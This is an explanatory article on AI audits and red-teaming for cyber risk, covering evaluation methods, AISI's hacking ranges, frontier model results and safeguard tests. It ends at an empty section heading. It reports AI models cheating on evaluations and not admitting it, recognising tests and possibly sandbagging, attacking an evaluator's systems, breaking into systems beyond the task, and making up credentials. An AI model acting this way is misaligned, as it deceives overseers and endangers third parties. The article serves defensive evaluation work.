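# AI auditing and red-teaming as defences against AI-enabled cyber threats

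## What AI audits and red-team exercises are, and the cyber threats they address

In an AI audit, someone other than the people responsible systematically checks an AI developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. In AI red-teaming, people or AI systems act as adversaries to find failures before real adversaries do. Governments, AI companies and outside evaluators now use both to address the danger from general-purpose AI models, which have become good at hacking. A model that helps a company find vulnerabilities in its own software can also help an attacker find them. Evaluators have to test the model to learn how much it would help, because nobody can tell from its design.

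The terminology is not yet settled. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the relation of red-teaming to evaluation and penetration testing as still "being discovered". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define some of the terms more clearly. An evaluation measures some property of a model or a company, while verification determines whether a particular claim is true. An audit may involve both, but it requires a qualified party to examine the evidence systematically so that others can rely on the conclusion. For example, an auditor might check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which probing the model would not reveal. Audits vary considerably in rigour, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade them.

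Tests of the models themselves mostly measure either capabilities or safeguards. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with some safeguards switched off. A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections stop people from misusing it. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests, and cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block requests or outputs linked to hacking. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Red-teaming can serve either purpose. For example, an expert might spend a week trying to jailbreak a model to test its safeguards, or try to get the best possible attack out of an unprotected version to test its capabilities.

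Ordinary penetration tests and red-team exercises target the system that is itself at risk. The computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *penetration testing* as tests in which assessors, usually under set constraints, try to get round a system's security features, and a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. An AI model, by contrast, may help a customer break into somebody else's network even when the developer's own servers are secure. Developers also need penetration tests, for instance to learn whether intruders could steal a model, but these tests do not show what the model would do for a paying user.

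AI developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other large companies, put the most effort into testing. Third-party evaluators are public or private bodies outside the developer that test or review its models or practices. The British government's evaluator is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates from 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 leading systems. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own.

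### From war games to language models

Red-teaming is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) begins its history with the US military of the 1960s, whose red teams represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the practice to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would and identify the weaknesses that needed repair.

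*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains an early proposal for red-teaming AI. It names AI-enabled cyber attack and defence as one of two promising places to begin, but leaves open what skills the testers would need. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term "red-teaming".

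In August 2023, leading AI companies let attendees at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, test their language models. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described this as the first public red-teaming event of its kind; the White House science office, where Mislove worked, had helped to design it. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, spread over 21 challenges that covered bias and other harms as well as security. Each person therefore had roughly eight conversations of about nine messages each. An exercise this broad and shallow can find unexpected failures, but it reveals little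 about what a determined criminal could get out of a model in a month.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of models that posed serious national security risks to share the results of their red-team safety tests. President Trump rescinded it.

### The threats

Most cyber testing concerns people who use AI as a tool to find flaws in software, write malware or run a whole intrusion. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert review, reports the review's findings that criminals are actively using general-purpose AI in attacks and that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs.

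In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation running on Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

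Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check all its output. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That was a fair assessment of a 2025 model, but it is a poor guide to later ones. Anthropic also could not see what the group did with other companies' models.

AI agents (models that act through software tools) may also attack systems that nobody told them to attack. Two incidents in July 2026 grew out of tests. One began in the UK government's own testing, and in the other, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers therefore have to consider the model itself as the adversary for this threat, and harm can start in the test itself.

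### How testers scope an exercise

The choices that testers and the developer make before a test begins heavily affect what it can establish. They should start with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would be after, and where AI would help them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes how those developers do this. They begin with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, and use past disasters like the NotPetya malware as a guide. They write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique and the likely damage, and map each attack as a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. Then they look for bottlenecks, the steps that currently defeat most attackers, because help from an AI model would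 matter most there and tests of those steps are the most worthwhile. They should also record their assumptions about the attacker's skill, tools and money, and revise the threat model after new incidents.

Testers also have to decide which system to test. A bare model, a chatbot with filters and an agent with tools may fail differently even when they share the same underlying model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while sending data out through one of its tools, and a tester who reads only the text will pass it. For safeguard tests, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the system as users will get it, because protections that work individually can leave a gap when combined.

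Testers' access to a model varies. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its inner workings, such as its written reasoning. White-box access extends to its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, most third-party evaluators had only black-box access. An audit of a company needs other material, such as system logs, internal reports and interviews with staff.

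What a test measures depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. If a model refuses a hacking task, the tester learns about its refusals but not its hacking skill. Capability evaluators therefore ask for a version with minimal safeguards. Developers often test a model before and after they add protections. They then test it again as close to release as possible, because late training can change what a model can do.

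With the safeguards off, testers commonly set capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a target system. A cyber range is a harder test in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack in a simulated network. Both differ from real attacks, because capture-the-flag tasks specify what to look for and may have solutions in the training data, while cyber ranges often have no defenders. Some evaluators convert such results into a cyber time horizon, the length of security task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On AISI's tasks, the horizon at 50 per cent success rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

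All of these scores depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts and computing. A weak result may only mean that they put in too little. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and finds engagements that ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes matching a red team's expertise, size, time and starting access to the attacker it stands in for, on a scale that rises from persistent non-state groups to well-funded states. At the top of that scale, the testers would get insider credentials and physical access to buildings. Even then, Brundage and colleagues point out, drawing on penetration testing, that a break-in would show the defences are too weak for attackers of that calibre, but a real state-level attacker might still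 succeed where the testers failed.

A score also needs a threshold, set in advance, at which the developer will act. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, along with the capabilities they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading companies committed to publishing such frameworks. A threshold can be based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a crude proxy for danger, or on the level of risk, which is what matters but is very hard to estimate. Most companies use capabilities, which fall between the two, and Meta uses outcomes. Cyber thresholds often describe a model that lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, or one that can run an attack from start to finish by itself. Many also mention zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.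 The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026.

| Company | Cyber threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond public tools, that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
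| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; automated use of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft | Four grades; "high" is meaningful help to attackers of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI | Two grades; "high" is removing the bottlenecks to larger operations, and "critical" includes working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems with no human help |

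The thresholds depend on words like "significantly" and "meaningful", which the Forum concedes nobody has defined. No single test settles whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the developer judges from the evidence as a whole. The thresholds also focus more on unskilled attackers. Microsoft's top grade covers well-resourced experts, but the frameworks in general include little about them, even though a group of this kind carried out the 2025 espionage campaign.

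Rules of engagement are the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test starts (NIST, 2008). In a penetration test, they typically specify which machines the testers may attack and when to stop. For an AI agent, they must also specify what the agent may access, including whether it can use the internet. The contract may also set what the evaluators can publish. Many developers keep a redaction right, which lets them remove non-public information from an evaluator's report.

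### From a result to a defence

Test results protect people only if someone acts on them. Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track each finding, fix it and check that the fix has caused no new problems.

The most direct response is to delay or restrict a model's release. A developer can give a new model first to vetted security professionals, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same help. But applicants can fake credentials, and small organisations may lack the staff to meet the vetting requirements. A delay also helps only if defenders use the time.

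Developers can also strengthen the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI have both found problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. When AISI compared two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected one for certain kinds of malicious request. Yet AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Better safeguards make misuse slower and more expensive, which will deter some criminals but not a patient state.

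Audits and red-team exercises can also help others defend their own systems. When a model finds a flaw in real software, the tester can report it, and the software's maker can issue a patch that works against every attacker, whatever model they use. Evaluators and developers can also warn defenders about what models can now do and how attackers are using them, as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign.

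Patches and warnings matter most with open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer can't recall them or enforce safeguards on them. AISI, citing outside data from 2025, reported that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a developer that withholds a dangerous capability gives defenders about half a year to prepare.

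## Testing how well models can hack: Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose language model. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic (2026) called it the company's most capable model to date and described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Because the model was also much better at hacking, Anthropic at first gave it only to organisations that would use it to secure software. Two months later, the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

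### The tests before release

To break into a system through its software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability and then exploit it, which means building something that turns the weakness into access or damage. Anthropic reported a large improvement in both skills with Mythos Preview. One of its benchmarks, SCONE-Bench, tests them together on 405 smart contracts (programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hold and move money) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model gets a contract's code and has to find the flaw and take the money in a simulation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, reports that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability Anthropic tried.

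Anthropic also found that the model could often use a flaw to run any program on the target (arbitrary code execution), even with little information about the flaw. Earlier models rarely managed this. Mythos Preview did less well on long operations, completing 29.2 per cent of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks that a model must carry through from start to finish.

AISI also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from both of the institute's tests of hacking ability. One is a suite of 95 capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Each task isolates a skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes)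 in the two lower tiers and 50 million in the two upper ones, and recent models got about five attempts at each task. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of its attempts at them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it scored 71.4 per cent on expert tasks in AISI's comparison, ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6, GPT-5.4 at 52.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6. Mythos Preview's score differed by 4.4 points between AISI's two reports, more than its 2.8-point gap with GPT-5.5, so it is unclear from these figures which of the two was the better hacker. Both were clearly ahead of the other models.

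A model can be good at single tasks and still fail to string them together, so AISI also tests models on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt on either range. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

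| Model | Full solutions of The Last Ones | Full solutions of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in AISI's first report, 3 of 10 in a later one | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so these counts are better evidence of what a model can do at all than of which model is best. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

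The last row of the table comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May after Anthropic supplied a checkpoint from later in the model's development. Epoch AI identifies this checkpoint as the version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. AISI's pre-release test had therefore covered a weaker model than the one Anthropic released, and the difference was large enough to turn a failure on Cooling Tower into a success.

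### Project Glasswing and the general release

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in usage credits to what Airbus Protect (2026) calls a limited group of defensive partners. The group included Mozilla, Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, Palo Alto Networks at first expected attackers to have comparable models in about six months, but soon said the timetable had shortened considerably.

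The partners found many vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 423 security issues in its Firefox browser in April, a record for the company. Palo Alto Networks reported that three weeks of work with Mythos Preview and other new models had matched a year of penetration testing. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. Some of the flaws found in those months had probably not reached the public records yet.

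It is less clear how much of this was due to the model. Epoch AI's June 2026 review assesses finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and reaches different conclusions about each. For exploitation, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI says that some sceptics thought the two models were about equal because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, often on benchmarks where both models were already near the maximum score.

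The rise in recorded vulnerabilities coincided with a rise in spending on finding them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large body of code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good. It may also mean that curl has few flaws left, in which case no tool could have found many.

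A fair comparison would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and the same budget, but the best models already score near the top of every public benchmark of this kind that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This is a less dramatic claim than Anthropic's, but such an advantage could matter a lot to a security team, because people have to check each report before they fix anything.

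On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests (36.7 per cent on CyScenarioBench, for example). It also launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Hacking ability had risen since April, so the capability tests gave no new reason for less caution. Anthropic's case for a general release rested on the safeguards, which those tests don't measure. Holding back would also have achieved less by then, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5.

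### The cyber time horizon

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. The May report measures the cyber time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, which gives shorter horizons than the more common 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, though this figure applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite.

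A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. At the slower rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would reach 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. At the faster rate, it would reach 94 minutes after one year and a little over nine hours after two.

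These estimates depend on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. Other groups get broadly similar results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or about 4.3 times a year. For software engineering, a broader skill, AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data. Even the lowest of these estimates is fast growth, but the difference between four and seven times a year matters to an organisation planning its defences.

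Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's faster trend. At the February rate, getting from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the time an expert needs for the suite's longest task, would take about five and a half doublings, or 26 months. By May 2026, eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend, partly because it had run out of harder tasks.

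### When models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest achievable score that the test can no longer distinguish them. That score may be well below 100 per cent. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, Epoch AI found that about 5 per cent of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of its 898 vulnerabilities allow the result the model must achieve, so a score of 60 per cent could be nearly perfect.

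A saturated test still shows the minimum a model can do. If a model solves every eight-hour task, a developer whose safety framework sets a threshold at that level knows that the model has crossed it. But the test no longer shows how much more the model can do, or whether a later model is better. It also can't support a claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. In November 2024 AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument about offensive cyber skills. Making this argument requires a test that a dangerous model would pass and the model in question fails, and by mid-2026 such tests were becoming scarce.

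AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could keep estimating time horizons. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and with the limit removed it also solved the sixth every time. Without a limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Attackers don't have to stop at 2.5 million tokens, so what a well-funded attacker could do with the model is more relevant to a release decision.

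METR had a similar problem with its software tasks. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long. METR said its suite could still have detected a much more capable model, but that measurements in this range were too unstable for precise comparisons.

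One remedy is to rebuild benchmarks with newer vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about an OpenAI model from later in 2026, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of real flaws in a browser component, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model's training data may have included information about the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. The two scores don't show which explanation is right, but the score on the rebuilt version is a better guide to how the model would do against up-to-date software.

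### Zero Energy

AISI also built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. AISI did not deliberately leave a route for the attacker, as it had in its earlier ranges, and the simulated company followed many practices that security experts recommend.

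On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had beaten the range in the first round of testing. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

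The two successful models still differed in speed and cost on the range. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw behaviour new to its ranges. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones didn't work.

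OpenAI had already placed its Astra models in the top cyber grade of its safety framework. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* explains that a model can qualify as "Critical" even without zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, if it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a difficult target given only a high-level goal. The grade requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's judgement of both models. Zero Energy mostly provides evidence about whole attacks, since the models had to take over a reasonably secure network from start to finish.

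The best public evidence on exploits against real products comes from a test by the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model attempted 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. It solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. It discovered several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system, and Irregular is reporting them to the makers. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results are in slight tension with OpenAI's threshold, which refers to "many hardened" systems. Whether the two assessments conflict depends on how hardened a system has to be, which OpenAI's definition doesn't specify.

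Irregular's difficulty tiers may be unreliable. It sorts challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly with difficulty, from 14 to 15 to 17 per cent. Human experts are evidently not very good at predicting which challenges will be hard for an AI model. This also affects time horizons, which measure difficulty by human working time.

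The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours. A week earlier, the agency had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said this was largely because hacking software was widely available and attackers could combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

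Real attacks were therefore well behind the best test results, but they may not stay that far behind for long. By mid-2026, AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models. At that rate, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would be freely available by about mid-2027.

### How far to trust the scores

In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, nobody defends the network and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, though defenders and alarms both matter in a real attack. AISI concluded from its April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Zero Energy had better security controls, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it had no security team watching either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI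 also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same results.

Results on Irregular's narrower tasks suggest that the missing defenders matter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52 per cent on evasion, which means getting past defences unnoticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51 per cent, although the two models differed greatly in almost everything else. Evasion is the skill a live security team would test most. In April AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would test this directly.

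Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the ranges when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. In separate work, AISI found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The simple software that AISI wraps around a model for its time-horizon tests also lowers scores. The lack of defenders has the opposite effect, making models look stronger, but there is no reason to think that these errors cancel out. A high score on an undefended range is good evidence of technical skill but much weaker evidence that an attack on a well-run company would succeed.

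#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also work out that somebody is testing it. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely). Although AISI had tried to conceal where the agent was, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

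A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 AISI tested ten methods for detecting it. The experiment with OpenClaw shows that models can pick up the information they would need to sandbag a cyber test, but not that any model has done so. Sandbagging mainly makes low scores less reliable, because a model that follows the rules can't succeed at a task beyond its ability. Test recognition therefore casts little doubt on the Zero Energy results. It would cast more doubt on a developer's claim that a model was safe to release because it had failed a hacking test.

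#### Models that cheat

High scores can also mislead because the model may have broken the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI defined cheating as going outside the scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. All five models tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted them to.

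The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of test runs in which each model made an attempt:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the small gaps in the table could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest figures is probably real. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of its training matter more.

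AISI used another language model to identify the attempts by reading the record of each run. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so the rates are minimum estimates.

Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40 per cent of its cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

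These attempts may not have distorted AISI's published scores. Staff read the transcripts behind every published capability result, and to the best of AISI's knowledge no successful cheating remains in those results. Even if every attempt succeeded and nobody noticed, cheating in 8 per cent of a model's runs could add at most 8 points to its average score. The distortion could be larger on the hardest tasks if models mostly cheat when they are stuck. A more capable model might also cheat in ways that neither the staff nor the monitor would spot.

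The American government's CAISI also found agents cheating in its evaluations, and built a tool to search old transcripts for cheating. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, too. AISI cites that case as an example of how cheating can slow down an evaluator's work or even invalidate the results. An evaluator with only a few days before a release may not have enough time to check for it.

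Cheating can also put other systems at risk. AISI set a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept looking for a way round and eventually used a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. In a separate incident that July, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

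## Testing the safeguards against criminal use

AISI switched off the safeguards for its hacking tests, but a criminal with an ordinary account has to get past them. A safeguard test measures how much effort that takes. A good one also measures how often the safeguards block people with a legitimate reason to ask. Otherwise a model that refused every security question would get a perfect score, though it would be useless to defenders.

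These aims call for a different design from a capability test. A capture-the-flag task doesn't get easier or harder because a model has failed it before. In a safeguard test, the tester plays an attacker who learns from each refusal, so the result depends heavily on the tester's skill, time and knowledge of the defences. Testers also have to know what the developer intends to block. This is hard to define in security work, because attackers and defenders use the same tools. Anthropic sorts requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

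| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
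| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these matter so much for hacking because serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would soon find the work impractical.

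### Scale AI's exercise

Scale AI sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need it. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the company's methods and a test it ran in September 2026. Scale gave six models 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, each a single message written by a person. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the responses, counting a violation when one was geared towards attack and specific enough to act on.

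The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44 per cent of the prompts, or roughly 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent, or fewer than 19 prompts. With so many prompts, the random error on the highest figure is only about two percentage points, so the gaps between these groups are real for this set of prompts and this judge, but they may not hold for other kinds of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the network company Cisco, tested closed models with both single messages and longer conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods.

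A low violation rate can also make safeguards seem stronger than they are. If each of an attacker's prompts had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 prompts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. One useful answer is rarely enough for a whole attack, but an average over fixed prompts is still a poor measure of what a persistent attacker could get.

Scale describes a more detailed scoring method separately from the September test. Graders first score the request from the prompt alone, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious and a harmless answer can do the reverse. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, judging by what the user would still have to do. For example, working code brings a user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to find a target and no longer has to write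 the code.

The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. Scale rates a working vulnerability scanner as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces. Scale also counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, and writes four versions of each topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The September figures don't measure wrongful refusals, because every prompt in that set was an attempt at misuse, so the two models with the fewest violations may or may not be good at helping defenders.

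### How long a bypass takes

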